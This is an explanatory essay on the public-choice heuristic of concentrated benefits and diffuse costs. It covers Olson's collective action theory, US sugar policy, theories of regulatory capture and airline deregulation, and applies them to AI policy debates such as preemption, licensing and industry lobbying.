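# Concentrated benefits and diffuse costs: the public-choice heuristic and AI policy

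## What the heuristic says and why small groups organise more easily

"Concentrated benefits and diffuse costs" is a rule of thumb from public choice, the branch of economics that studies political decisions with the tools used to study markets. According to the heuristic, a policy can persist even though it costs the public more than it gives its beneficiaries, because the few who each gain a lot organise and the many who each lose a little do not. An interest is concentrated when each person who holds it has much to gain or lose, and diffuse when so many people share it that no one person's effort noticeably changes the outcome.

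The Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto used the idea to explain tariffs before it had its current name. In a passage quoted in *Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox* (Esteban and Ray, 2001), he argued that if a measure takes one franc from each of a thousand people and gives a thousand francs to one person, that person will fight hard for it, the thousand will resist weakly, and the one will probably win. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson supplied the theory that most later writers rely on. Commentators have since applied the idea to artificial intelligence, where a handful of companies have a very large stake in rules that affect nearly everyone.

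The mechanism has two steps. People who share an interest must first form a group that acts on it, and the group must then get the policy it wants. Olson's theory is mainly about the first step.

### The US sugar programme

American sugar is a favourite example. The federal government holds up its price in several ways. It limits how much sugar domestic processors may sell. It lends to processors against their sugar at a fixed rate and lets them hand over the sugar instead of repaying, which puts a floor under the price. It also admits only a set quantity of foreign sugar at a low tariff. The tariff on raw sugar is about 0.7 cents a pound within the quota and 15.4 cents beyond it. In 2022 refined beet sugar sold wholesale for 52.3 cents a pound in the United States, against a world price of 24.2 cents.

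In *Sugar Program* (2023), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed studies of who gains and who loses from US sugar policy. It put the gain to producers at $1.4 billion to $2.7 billion a year, the loss to sugar users at $2.5 billion to $3.5 billion, and the net loss to the economy at $780 million to $1.6 billion. These figures are rough because the studies span two decades and their results depend heavily on the gap between US and world prices.

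Spread over the whole US population, the users' loss would be about $7.50 to $10.50 per person. But "users" include refiners and food companies, which may absorb some of the higher price, and GAO's estimate of the cost that reaches consumers is lower, at $3 to $10 per person a year. Dividing the producers' gain among about 14,000 sugar farms gives each farm roughly $100,000 to $190,000 a year. The lowest figure per farm is about 10,000 times GAO's highest figure per consumer.

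The largest 1 percent of sugar farms planted a quarter of the acreage in 2022. If the gain is proportional to acreage, each of those 140 or so farms collects about $2.5 million to $4.8 million a year, far more than the average. The count of 14,000 farms is also somewhat high, because the underlying data list a farmer who rents land on shares from three landlords as three farms.

The sugar case fits the heuristic less neatly once food manufacturers are included. Sugar makes up as much as a tenth of the materials bill for sweets and chocolate, and GAO estimated that manufacturers lose up to $1.8 billion a year if they cannot pass the higher price on to their customers. One study in its review put the loss at about 18,500 food-manufacturing jobs and a third of US chocolate and confectionery output. Some confectioners have moved production to Mexico or Canada. Manufacturers are far fewer than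 consumers and have industry groups to represent them, yet they have not ended the programme. Since part of the cost is concentrated too, diffuse costs cannot fully explain the programme's survival, and sugar is partly a case of what the political scientist James Q. Wilson called interest-group politics. One plausible reason manufacturers lose is that most of them care less than growers do. Sugar is a small part of the cost of most processed foods, and a manufacturer can often raise its prices, while a grower's income depends directly on the price of sugar.

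The growers deny that they live off the public. They argue that they could compete in a free world market, but that none exists because other governments subsidise sugar and push the world price down. Their argument has some merit. US production costs are slightly below the world average, and ending the programme would raise the world price, so the gap between 52 and 24 cents overstates what American buyers would save. But foreign subsidies leave much of that gap unexplained. Brazil, which ships 40 percent of the world's sugar exports, gave its growers no support in 2021, while government support supplied 42 percent of American sugar farms' revenue.

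### Why a shared interest is not enough

Olson showed that people with a common interest, such as growers with $100,000 at stake, will not necessarily organise, even if they are all rational and agree on the goal. Before him, many social scientists took it for granted that groups tend to act on their common interests, much as one person acts on a personal interest.

Suppose an industry lobbies for a tariff. Once the tariff is law, every producer sells at the higher price, including those who gave nothing to the campaign. The tariff is a collective good for the industry, meaning that once someone provides it, nobody can feasibly withhold it from any member of the group, though it can harm everyone else. Each producer wants the campaign to succeed and wants the others to pay for it. Free riding means enjoying a collective good without helping to pay for it. In a large industry it is each producer's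 best choice, because the campaign will succeed or fail whatever that producer does. Olson saw the same logic in competitive markets. All the wheat farmers in a country would like a higher price for wheat, but none grows less to raise it.

Olson argued that sensible producers will not pay even if they realise that nothing will get done when everyone reasons this way, because one producer's payment does not change what the others do. In a large organisation, nobody notices when one member stops paying, so others do not stop in response. Olson also did not think loyalty would make up the shortfall. A state can draw on patriotism, a common culture and the need for law and order, yet no major state in modern history has managed to live on voluntary contributions instead of taxes.

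### When one member will pay for everyone

Small groups can sometimes escape the problem, and Olson worked out when. Let V be the total gain to the group from the collective good, C the cost of obtaining it, and F the fraction of the gain that goes to one particular member. That member receives F × V. Paying the whole cost alone is worthwhile if F × V is greater than C, or, dividing both sides by V, if

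F > C / V

In words, a member will pay alone only if its share of the group's gain exceeds the cost divided by that gain.

Suppose a tax break is worth $100 million to an industry, and a lobbying campaign that costs $10 million is sure to win it. The ratio of cost to value, C / V, is 10 percent. A firm with 20 percent of the industry gains $20 million from the tax break. It can pay for the whole campaign and still come out $10 million ahead, so it probably will, and its competitors collect the other $80 million without paying anything.

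If the same industry were divided into 1,000 equal firms, each would have a share of 0.1 percent, worth $100,000, and would lose $9.9 million by paying for the campaign alone. If they all split the cost, each would pay $10,000 and get $100,000 back. But a firm that keeps its $10,000 while the others pay does even better. On average, each dollar spent on the campaign brings the industry ten dollars, of which the firm that gave it receives one cent.

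Even when one member pays, the group usually gets less than it would like. Suppose the firm with the 20 percent share could spend another $1 million and win the industry a further $3 million. The industry would be $2 million better off, but the firm would receive only $600,000, so it stops. In Olson's notation, where T is the amount of the collective good (the size of the tax break, say), the firm stops when F × dV/dT = dC/dT, while the group as a whole does best when dV/dT = dC/dT. The smaller firms add nothing, because they already get more for free than they would have bought. Olson called this the "exploitation" of the great by the small, and thought it could help explain why large countries pay more than their share of NATO's costs.

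The condition also shows that "small group" is slightly misleading. An industry of 1,000 firms in which one firm has a fifth of the business can get its tax break, while an industry of 1,000 equal firms may not. The number of members matters because the largest share is usually smaller in a larger group, but unequal shares can offset this effect.

### Privileged, intermediate and latent groups

Olson used this to sort groups into three types. In a privileged group, at least one member gains enough to provide the good alone. The industry with the $100 million tax break is privileged if it consists of nine equal firms, since each gains about $11 million, more than the $10 million cost. With twenty equal firms, no firm will pay $10 million to gain $5 million, but any three could share the cost and profit, and each firm would notice if another stopped contributing. The outcome in such an intermediate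 group is hard to predict, because its members may strike a bargain or each may hold out in the hope that others will pay. The 1,000 equal firms are a latent group, in which no member's contribution makes a noticeable difference to any other member. Olson held that a latent group will not provide itself with the good unless its members have some reason to contribute besides the good itself.

Organising also takes time and money. Before the group has won anything, somebody has to find the members, get them to agree on who pays what, and hire staff, and the total cost grows with the number of people involved. But firms that compete for customers have little reason to compete when they lobby. If one firm sells more at a given price, the others sell less, whereas a firm that joins a campaign for lower taxes takes nothing away from the existing members and may share the cost.

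Some large groups do organise, and Olson explained this by selective incentives, which are rewards or penalties that depend on whether a person contributes to the group. A union that makes membership a condition of employment uses a penalty. Olson's later dictionary entry *collective action* (2008) lists gentler incentives. Doctors' and lawyers' associations offer their members journals, referrals and insurance. American farm organisations get most of their members by deducting dues from the rebates that farm co-operatives and insurance companies pay to their customers. People join for the service, and their membership also supports the group's lobbying.

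This bears on sugar, because by Olson's own test 14,000 farms look like a latent group. The average farm has less than a hundredth of one percent of the gain. Two features of the industry probably help. The very large farms have stakes in the millions. And nearly all the sugar passes through a few hands: GAO counted 13 processors with sales allotments in 2022, at least 11 of them either co-operatives or in the hands of families and companies that also own sugar farms. Thirteen organisations can bargain with one another in a way that thousands of farms cannot, and a co-operative already has a membership and a way of collecting money from it. (Adam Smith, as Olson points out, thought farmers were the people who could not combine, because they lived too far apart.)

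Sugar consumers have nothing comparable. Olson knew of no major country in which most consumers belong to an organisation that works mainly for consumers. The same is true of taxpayers and the unemployed, who have no workplace to picket. With $3 to $10 a year at stake, most consumers have no reason even to learn that the programme exists, a situation economists call rational ignorance.

### Is it true that larger groups do worse?

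Theorists broadly accept that each member of a larger group tends to contribute less, but they disagree about whether the group's total contribution also falls. The outcome of a political fight depends on the total, and a thousand people who each do a little may achieve more than ten who each do a lot.

Whether small groups organise more easily depends partly on whether members have to divide the benefit. A 10 percent tariff is worth as much to each producer whether there are ten producers or a hundred, but each producer's share of a fixed subsidy budget shrinks as the group grows. Several theorists after Olson argued that his claim holds for divided benefits but fails for undivided ones. Esteban and Ray went further, with a model in which groups compete for a prize and each group's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort by all groups. Each member weighs the prize against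 the cost of effort, so the result depends on how fast the marginal cost (the cost of one more unit of effort) rises. If it rises more than in proportion to the effort a member already makes, the larger group is more likely to win even when its members must divide the prize. If it rises exactly in proportion, so that total cost grows with the square of effort, size makes no difference when the prize is fully divided, but the larger group is more likely to win if any part is undivided.

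For example, suppose many groups compete for a grant of fixed size, and one group has four times as many members as another. Each member of the larger group stands to receive a quarter as much, and so will work only until the marginal cost of effort is about a quarter as high. If marginal cost rises with the square of effort, each of them puts in about half as much effort. The larger group therefore produces about twice as much effort in total.

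This corrects Olson, who simply subtracted costs from benefits. How much it helps a diffuse interest depends partly on whether people contribute time or money. The condition is natural for time, since there are only 24 hours in a day and each hour given up hurts more than the last, but it is less natural for money from people who have plenty of it. Esteban and Ray expect large groups to form in fights over things like welfare or job training, and small, narrow ones in fights over tariffs and tax cuts, where rich groups give money instead of time. They also show that when members divide the prize, those in a larger group get less per head, however often the group wins.

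The model also fails on the sugar figures. If 333 million consumers have $10 each at stake, 14,000 farms have about $150,000 each, and everyone faces the same steeply rising cost of effort, it predicts that consumers will win more than nineteen times in twenty. But the growers have kept their programme for decades. Its mistake is to treat the first bit of effort as free, so that all 333 million consumers make some effort.

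Experiments give a different kind of evidence, but for a long time laboratories were too small to test a claim about large groups, and most studies used four to six people. In *Public good provision by large groups*, Weimann, Brosig-Koch and colleagues (2019) linked four German university laboratories over the internet so that up to 100 students could play at once. In each of ten rounds, every participant received 120 euro cents and chose how much to put into a common pot and how much to keep. Every euro in the pot paid a fixed return to each member of the group, whether or not that member had contributed. With 100 players and a return of 2 cents, a player who gave a euro got 2 cents back, and the group got 2 euros in total. Each player always earned most by keeping the money, as does each of the 1,000 firms in the lobbying example.

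If Olson was right, players in the large groups should have given almost nothing. The table shows the average share of their money that players gave, and each row is based on eight groups.

| Group size | Return to each member per euro given | Round 1 | Round 10 | All rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 25 cents | 41.8% | 12.6% | 26.9% |
| 60 | 2 cents | 26.3% | 2.8% | 11.1% |
| 60 | 4 cents | 35.6% | 7.5% | 20.2% |
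| 100 | 2 cents | 32.1% | 3.7% | 13.4% |
| 100 | 4 cents | 39.1% | 7.7% | 22.8% |

Groups of 100 gave slightly more than groups of 60 at the same return, and with a return of 4 cents they did not differ significantly from groups of 8. Cutting the return from 4 cents to 2 reduced giving by more than 40 percent. After a second series, which brought the number of participants to 5,160, Weimann and colleagues concluded that people cooperate when they can easily see the advantage of everyone cooperating, and that group size alone does not prevent cooperation.

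The heuristic depends on a slightly different comparison, in which the same total benefit goes to few people or to many. Some of the experimental groups can be compared this way. When each euro given was worth €1.20 to the whole group, groups of 20, 30 and 60 gave 12.0, 10.3 and 11.1 percent respectively, so size made hardly any difference. When each euro was worth €2, groups of 8 gave 26.9 percent and groups of 100 gave 13.4 percent, which is closer to what Olson would have expected.

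So the prediction that large groups provide nothing is wrong, at least in the laboratory. But giving fell over the rounds in every treatment, and by the tenth round it was down to between about 3 and 10 percent in the groups of 60 and 100 in the two series, which would be little funding for a permanent lobby. The game also leaves out most of what Olson thought helped small groups. The players were anonymous and could not talk to each other, and no member gained enough to make paying alone worthwhile, so, as Weimann and colleagues acknowledge, cooperation was no more rational in a group of 8 than in a group of 100.

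Sandler (2015), in *Collective action*, reviews fifty years of this work and finds that Olson's propositions hold up best when one member's enjoyment of the good leaves less for the others, contributions simply add up, each member takes what the others give as fixed, and taking part requires money, time or effort. The first condition need only hold weakly, because if each member's benefit shrinks even slowly as the group grows, it will be close to nothing in a large enough group.

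For sugar, the effort of taking part is probably the condition that matters most. The laboratory removes almost all of that effort, since the players were already sitting at a screen with money to give. A consumer who wants cheaper sugar has to learn about the quota, find an organisation that opposes it and join. An hour spent doing this is worth more than the $10 a year it might save, but it is negligible for a farm with $100,000 at stake.

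## How organised groups obtain policies, and when the wider public wins

An organised group still needs politicians to adopt its policy, and the people who will pay for the policy can usually outvote the group. In *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957), the economist Anthony Downs explained why they seldom do. He assumed that politicians compete for votes much as firms compete for customers, and that voters weigh the effort of learning about a policy against what they could gain from knowing about it. One vote almost never decides an election, so voters gain almost nothing from this knowledge, and most stay rationally ignorant of most policies.

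The same reasoning implies that hardly anyone should vote. Downs suggested that some people vote to keep democracy alive, then conceded that they could free ride on others who do. Levine (1981) argues in *Revisionism Revised?* that if voters sometimes act from public duty, it is hard to insist that politicians never do. Rational ignorance is probably best read as a strong tendency.

### Regulation as something an industry buys

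In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), Stigler argued that, as a rule, an industry acquires its regulation from politicians, who design and run it mainly for the industry's benefit. In return, the industry provides votes and resources such as campaign contributions, help with fundraising and jobs for party workers. Economists had previously mostly assumed that governments regulate industries to protect the public from monopolies and other market failures.

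Industries rarely ask for cash, because a subsidy attracts new firms that then share it. Stigler's example was the quota on imported oil, which cost Americans at least $5 billion a year. A cash payment of $2.5 billion would have been worth as much to the refiners if they had not had to share it with new firms. Industries usually want limits on new entrants, obstacles to rival products (butter producers would like to suppress margarine) or official minimum prices. The Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB), which decided which airlines could fly between American states and what fares they could charge, had not let in any new major airline since its creation in 1938.

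Stigler believed that voters would have rejected the oil quotas in a direct and informed referendum. But voters elect a representative who decides on hundreds of policies. A representative who denies ten large industries their privileges makes ten enemies, each ready to fund a rival candidate, and earns little gratitude from the public, which has hardly noticed.

Stigler's evidence for this was thin. One test used the weight limits that American states placed on trucks in the early 1930s. The limits were tighter where railroads made shorter hauls and so faced more competition from trucks, which suggests that the railroads influenced them. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, report an alternative explanation that doesn't involve railroad influence. Hauls may be longer in thinly populated states, where heavy trucks also endanger fewer people,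 and this could explain the looser limits there.

### Why the winner gets less than it wants

Peltzman (1976), in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation*, put Stigler's argument into a formula. A politician chooses whom to favour, and by how much, so as to maximise

M = n·f − (N − n)·h

Here M is the politician's majority. Of N voters, n gain from the policy and the other N − n pay for it. f is the chance that a gainer votes for the politician minus the chance that a gainer votes against. For these payers, h is the chance of a vote against the politician minus the chance of a vote for. Voters who know nothing about the policy and stay at home, or vote at random, add nothing to f or h.

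Suppose 10,000 of a million voters gain from a policy and the other 990,000 lose. If f is 60 percent, the policy brings the politician 6,000 votes. If h is 0.5 percent, the losers take away 4,950, and the politician comes out 1,050 ahead. If two more losers in every thousand turn against the politician, h rises to 0.7 percent, the losers take away 6,930, and the politician ends up 930 behind.

The chance f rises with each gainer's benefit, which is the total transfer left after the group's spending on organising and campaigning, divided by n. A larger group therefore has more possible supporters, but each has less reason to help. The chance h rises with what each loser pays and falls as the group spends more on calming the losers.

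Peltzman's main result is that even a group that wins outright gets less than it wants. Suppose a product costs $20 to make, and buyers take 40 million units at $60 and another million for every dollar off the price. Producers earn the most at $60, a profit of $1,600 million. At $59 they sell 41 million units and earn $1 million less, while buyers save about $40 million, so a politician who gets any votes at all from lower prices will insist on the cut. The politician will keep cutting until the next dollar off would lose as much support among producers as it wins among buyers. That point lies somewhere between $60 and the competitive price of $20, but this condition alone does not determine where.

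The economist Gary Becker later argued that each further rise in price takes more from buyers than it gives to producers. Because of this waste, resistance at some point grows faster than the industry's willingness to pay for the policy.

Politicians also have reason to treat the losers unequally. If some buyers would react strongly to a high price, politicians can benefit from subsidising them and charging the rest more. American regulators long made railroads run passenger trains on routes the companies wanted to abandon, and the railroads accepted this because other rules favoured them. Favours also vary within an industry. Under the oil quotas of 1959, the smallest refineries could import 11.4 percent of their daily input and the largest only 3.8 percent, because owners of small firms have votes and grievances too. This is why Peltzman concluded that regulators seldom serve a single economic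 interest.

The model has only one politician. Weingast (1981), in *Regulation, Reregulation, and Deregulation*, objected that congressional committees, presidents, courts and agencies all share in American policy decisions. He expected a policy to last as long as presidents took little interest, courts followed their precedents, and public opinion and the balance between interest groups held steady. If any of these conditions changes, the groups that lost under the policy have a chance to change it.

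### Wilson's four types of politics

Stigler and Peltzman mostly had in mind policies with few winners and many losers. Wilson also considered the other combinations and gave each a name.

| | Costs diffuse | Costs concentrated |
|---|---|---|
| **Benefits concentrated** | Client politics: controls on airline entry and fares, 1938 | Interest-group politics: rules on unfair labour practices, 1935 and 1947 |
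| **Benefits diffuse** | Majoritarian politics: Social Security, 1935 | Entrepreneurial politics: car safety, 1966 |

*Types of Policy and Types of Politics* (Gustavsson 1980) explains that in client politics, the beneficiaries try to keep the policy out of sight so that the people paying for it do not organise. Interest-group politics involves more public conflict. Unions and employers, for example, both have lobbyists and lawyers, and neither side wins permanently. Congress restricted employers' conduct in 1935 and unions' in 1947. Majoritarian politics gives no small group a special reason to lobby, so the outcome depends largely on what people think government ought to do.

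Entrepreneurial politics fits the heuristic poorly, because the people with the most at stake are organised and still lose. Part of the explanation is that someone else does the organising for the public. A senator who champions car safety gets publicity and perhaps votes. These rewards are private, so the senator does not face the free-rider problem that stops each driver from starting a campaign. A scandal also helps, because people who would never look up a safety standard will hear about one on the news.

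The campaign for car safety had both a leader and a scandal. The lawyer Ralph Nader attacked the industry in *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965), and General Motors hired private detectives to investigate him. In March 1966 the company's president had to apologise before a Senate subcommittee, and the safety law followed in September. Wilson noticed that reformers in such fights like to use a particular company or victim to represent the problem. They also resist compromise, since a bill that accommodates the industry loses the moral appeal that brought it support.

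Politicians may look after an unorganised public if they expect it to become angry and to know whom to blame at the next election, according to *Assessing the Lay of the Land*, a textbook chapter on interest groups.

It is less clear how often scandals lead to policy change. In *Billionaire Backlash*, the political scientists Pepper Culpepper and Taeku Lee argue that a corporate scandal can turn vague public opinion into outrage. Prospect's reviewer writes that this temporarily embarrasses the legislators who usually side with lobbyists, and that reformers can pass laws during that time that would otherwise fail. But the Niskanen Center, introducing its interview *Can corporate scandals reinvigorate democracy*, calls the record of policy change mixed, especially in the United States. Even after a law passes, the public moves on, while the companies deal every week with the agency that enforces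 it.

### What Wilson's case studies found

Wilson doubted the view, common among political scientists, that companies therefore end up controlling their regulators. He had nine authors each study a regulatory programme, including those of the CAB, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the Environmental Protection Agency. *Models of Regulation* (DeLong, 1982) reviews the resulting book. Wilson concluded that the general theory of capture was much too simple, and that looking for one cause behind all regulation makes no more sense than looking for one cause behind every illness.

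The studies also found several other influences on agencies. Lawyers, economists and engineers applied the standards of their professions, and agency heads drew on ideas they had learned at college. Officials also feared disasters. FDA officials most feared another thalidomide, the sedative that caused severe birth defects, and were less concerned about patients dying while a good drug awaited approval. CAB officials most feared the bankruptcy of a major airline.

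A board that fears airline bankruptcies will keep fares high and newcomers out, as the airlines would want, even if no airline has lobbied it. Anyone looking for industry influence therefore cannot tell from the outcome alone whether lobbying or the fear of bankruptcy produced it.

Wilson admitted that the agencies in the book were not chosen according to any particular plan, and DeLong found the chapters too unsystematic to persuade a sceptic. Nine hand-picked programmes can refute the idea that industries always control their regulators, but they provide little evidence of how often industries do.

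### How the airlines lost

In 1971 the airlines were among Stigler's best examples of an industry protected by regulation. Congress removed that protection with the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, which phased out control of routes and fares by 1983 and scheduled the Civil Aeronautics Board to close in 1985. The industry had money and organisation, and it fought the bill hard. Most of the benefit went to travellers, who were largely unorganised and many of whom seldom flew.

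Reformers had been making the case against airline regulation for years. Economists had published studies of what regulation cost, and airlines in California and Texas had shown that looser control of entry could benefit the public. In 1975 Senator Edward Kennedy, with the help of the law professor Stephen Breyer, held hearings on the Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB). Reason's *The Curious Politics of Deregulation* recounts that only the airlines and their unions defended the system at the hearings. According to a Hoover Institution essay, regulation's organised defenders later split. Even the CAB, after some initial resistance, campaigned for its own abolition, though officials who want power would be expected to oppose it. Derthick and Quirk, in *The Politics of Deregulation* (1985), found important similarities in trucking and telecommunications, where a diffuse public interest also beat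 powerful companies and unions.

Peltzman (1989) offered a public-choice reply in *The Economic Theory of Regulation after a Decade of Deregulation*, arguing that an industry stops defending regulation effectively once regulation stops paying. According to the *Summary of the Papers* in Brookings Papers on Economic Activity (1989), regulation was worth about 10 percent of revenue to the airlines and their employees until the late 1960s. But airlines that could not compete on price added flights instead, and the summary reports that the average share of seats filled fell from 63 percent in the 1950s to 48 percent in the early 1970s. On this account, the airlines had little left to protect by 1978.

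Levine and the economist Roger Noll disputed the facts, maintaining that the airlines' gains from regulation were rising when deregulation came. Peltzman's account also does not easily explain why the airlines fought to keep regulation that was supposedly worthless to them. Perhaps they feared deregulation because nobody could tell which carriers would survive open competition, and their unions may still have been gaining from regulation.

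Peltzman accepted that trucking deregulation did not fit the theory. Regulation had raised unionised truckers' wages by more than 30 percent, and this premium was growing when Congress removed the controls. The airlines did not regain their protection. *Why Weren't the Airlines Reregulated?* notes that twenty-five years of competition had hurt airlines, unions and suppliers while greatly benefiting the unorganised travelling public.

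### Can the heuristic ever be wrong?

Peltzman's reply is fair to the extent that it rests on figures available before 1978, such as the share of empty seats. Without such figures it would be circular, because one could infer from the airlines' defeat that they no longer had much at stake, and then explain the defeat by their small stake. If we always decide afterwards that the winner was the concentrated interest, no outcome can count against the heuristic, which makes it uninformative.

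Posner (1974), in *Theories of Economic Regulation*, complained that the economic theory of regulation was "so spongy that virtually any observations can be reconciled with it". Farming has a huge number of producers and local telephone service has very few, yet both obtained favourable regulation. A defender of the theory can say that the telephone company succeeded because it had no free riders, and that the farmers succeeded because they had votes and because 10,000 members who give $1 each raise as much as ten who give $1,000. Both explanations are plausible, but nobody could have used them together to predict which industries would succeed.

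Whether a policy counts as a concentrated benefit or a concentrated cost also depends on what it is compared with. Gustavsson gives the example of cutting the Swedish tax rate on one income bracket from 65 to 60 percent. The new rate is a concentrated benefit for people in that bracket compared with the existing rate, but a concentrated cost compared with no income tax at all.

Anyone who wants to use the heuristic as a prediction can avoid most of this by working in a fixed order:

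1. Fix the policy and what will happen without it. For the airlines in 1977, that means the deregulation bill against continued control by the CAB.
2. List who gains and who loses. Travellers and would-be new airlines gain. Established airlines and their unions probably lose, and so may small towns that depend on unprofitable flights.
3. Estimate the stake per head, as a range, from figures available before the decision. If nobody can tell how the costs will fall, a common situation that the legal scholar Peter Schuck raised against Wilson's scheme, make no prediction.
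4. Note who is already organised, with what money, staff and members. *Assessing the Lay of the Land* sorts policies by this alone, because groups help to decide who bears a policy's costs in the first place. It is better to record stakes and organisation separately, since the heuristic is a claim about how one leads to the other.
5. Only then write down who will win, and by when.

This procedure wrongly predicts that the airlines will keep their protection under the airline bill, unless the estimate in step 3 shows that the protection had already lost its value. One wrong prediction does not refute a rule of thumb, but wrong predictions have to count against it. A fair test would start with proposals that the tester chose before knowing their outcomes, because a list of surviving privileges like the sugar programme contains only cases that the concentrated interest won.

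## What the heuristic implies for AI rules and regulatory capture

### Who gains and who loses from four AI policies

The table applies Wilson's types of politics to four AI policies. Each row compares adopting the policy with leaving things as they are.

| Policy | Who gains | Who loses | Closest type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption of state AI laws | AI companies that sell nationwide | People whom state laws protect; state lawmakers | Client politics |
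| Licensing of the most capable models | The public, if models become safer; leading developers, if rivals stay out | Developers that need a licence; customers, if prices rise | Entrepreneurial or client politics |
| Liability for harm by chatbots | Victims, their lawyers and future users | Chatbot companies and their insurers | Entrepreneurial politics |
| Permission to build a data centre | The developer, landowners, builders and AI users | Neighbours and electricity customers | Interest-group politics |

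Apart from its effect on state lawmakers, preemption looks like the simplest case. A company saves money if it can follow one set of rules instead of fifty, and most people who lose the protection of a state law lose only a little. State lawmakers, however, lose power, and they are already organised. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) covers a debate among a Utah lawmaker, a privacy advocate and an industry representative.

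Bills also combine preemption with other measures. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft that a safety group criticised for doing too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the same draft would require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. The companies most likely to gain from the freeze on state laws would therefore also face a new burden.

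Licensing is harder to classify. A licensing law would require developers to get government permission before training or releasing a model above a certain level of capability. If the law mainly makes models safer, developers pay and the public gains, as with the 1966 car safety law. If it mainly keeps out new firms, the leading developers gain and their customers pay, as air travellers did before deregulation in 1978. Deciding which description fits requires estimating how much a licence would cost a leading developer and how much it would cost a rival.

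The people a chatbot might harm are a diffuse group, since nobody knows in advance who they will be. Once the harm has happened, the victims are a few families with a terrible loss. These families don't have to organise anyone else, because a court awards damages only to those who sue, and lawyers who work for a share of the award have a strong interest in finding them. The lawsuits may lead to safer chatbots, which are still a collective good, but the families and lawyers have a private reason to pay for suing.

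The neighbours of a planned data centre are also few, and they can all attend the same council meeting. Households that pay more for electricity are the diffuse losers, so the heuristic suggests that Congress will ignore them. Yet News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (September 2026) reported that the only AI action Congress could plausibly take before the elections was a measure on consumers' electricity costs. It also called the measure relatively toothless, which fits the heuristic better.

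### Will AI companies want strict rules or weak ones?

A common warning is that leading AI companies will seek strict rules to shut out rivals. The economist Bruce Yandle used the phrase "bootleggers and Baptists" for alliances between groups that want the same rule for different reasons. It comes from laws against selling alcohol on Sundays, which Baptists supported on moral grounds and bootleggers supported because the laws closed the legal shops. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, casts AI safety advocates, whom it considers mostly sincere, as the Baptists and the leading developers as the bootleggers.

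R Street argues that the developers have a strong motive for regulatory capture because they face intense competition. Five or six companies have taken turns at the frontier, about ten more are close behind, and prices adjusted for quality have fallen by about 80 percent since 2023. The developers have also already paid to set up lobbying operations, whereas firms that don't exist yet can't lobby. This applies Olson well, but it establishes only a motive, and R Street gives no example of an AI rule that a leading developer obtained through capture. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has called the concern about capture "transparently, intellectually dishonest", according to Reason, but his denial is weak evidence because he would presumably say so whether or not the concern was justified.

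In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) applies the phrase "concentrated benefits and diffuse costs" to technology rules, and would rather have courts handle AI under existing law on fraud, contracts and injuries. Dickinson's main example is California's privacy law of 2018. A wealthy property developer had funded a ballot initiative on privacy, and legislators hurried through their own law to head it off, relying partly on wording from lobbyists and industry insiders. Industry shaped the details, but it might have faced no such law without the developer, who acted much like one of Wilson's entrepreneurs.

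The opposite warning is that AI companies will seek weak rules or none. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 policy experts for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, and most of them feared this. Some pointed to the EU's AI Act, where companies had pressed for a broad exemption for open-source models and for a higher computing threshold, so that the law would cover fewer models. Only three experts discussed the use of regulation against competitors. One of them thought that regulatory barriers to entry hardly matter when a single training run costs a billion dollars. Another said that developers were not yet seeking such barriers because they had not yet commercialised their products, but that explanation no longer holds. A former congressional staffer did say that large companies may want the law to require what they already do, so that competitors have to spend money to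 catch up, which is close to the bootleggers' strategy.

Both warnings are compatible with the heuristic, which predicts which groups will get their way but not what they want. Suppose a licence costs every developer $50 million a year in tests and paperwork. A leading firm with $10 billion in revenue can easily pay this. If the licence keeps out a rival that would have taken $200 million of its annual profit, the firm gains $150 million a year overall and should support the law. But if licensing also delays the firm's new models, at a cost of $500 million a year, it loses $350 million a year overall and should oppose the law. And if the law exempts small developers, the firm may bear the costs without gaining any protection from rivals. A prediction is therefore useful only if it specifies in advance which rule a given company will prefer.

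### Tabarrok's case against AI regulation

In *AI Regulation is Unsafe* (2024), Maxwell Tabarrok accepts that AI companies may be putting the world at risk, but argues that government involvement would probably make things worse. Tabarrok expects governments to favour small organised groups, neglect harms that fall abroad or after the next election, and compete with each other militarily. Tabarrok's main precedent is nuclear technology, where governments restricted civilian power and raced to build weapons. At a 2023 Senate hearing on AI, senators asked about royalties for local news media and the country singer Garth Brooks, which is roughly what public choice theory would predict.

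Tabarrok also argues that successful advocacy can backfire. In the 1970s, environmentalists won the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of projects before approving them. Tabarrok says oil and gas projects later got exemptions that solar and wind farms did not, so the law now hinders the replacement of fossil fuels.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had recently left OpenAI, replied to Tabarrok that supporters of regulation know all this. They argue that regulation often goes wrong but that unregulated development of human-level AI would go worse. Kokotajlo himself had thought capture was the most likely outcome, so he wanted targeted rules, such as requiring companies to tell the public what their internal systems can do. He also thought a simple pause would be harder to capture than a complicated scheme of tests and safeguards.

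The AI researcher Richard Ngo doubted that supporters had thought much about capture, since he had seen hardly any writing on it. He also rejected the form of Kokotajlo's argument. If you think everything is doomed, Ngo argued, your best hope is that you are mistaken, and in that case you should avoid drastic measures that could do harm. He thought rules strict enough to satisfy the most pessimistic people might lead to totalitarianism, or put governments in charge of making AI safe when companies would have done it better. Kokotajlo answered that surgery often goes badly too, but we still operate on patients who would otherwise die. The two disagree mainly about how likely disaster is without regulation, which the heuristic cannot settle.

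A commenter called cousin_it asked why anyone who distrusts governments for being short-sighted would trust companies that care about next quarter's profit. Tabarrok answered that the price of an asset reflects its future. A retiring farmer won't exhaust the soil, because that would lower the price of the farm, whereas a politician about to leave office has nothing to sell. This is a fair point about harms that fall on the owner, but it works much less well for harm to other people, because shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth. If a company worth $500 billion causes $50 trillion of damage, its owners bear at most 1 percent of it.

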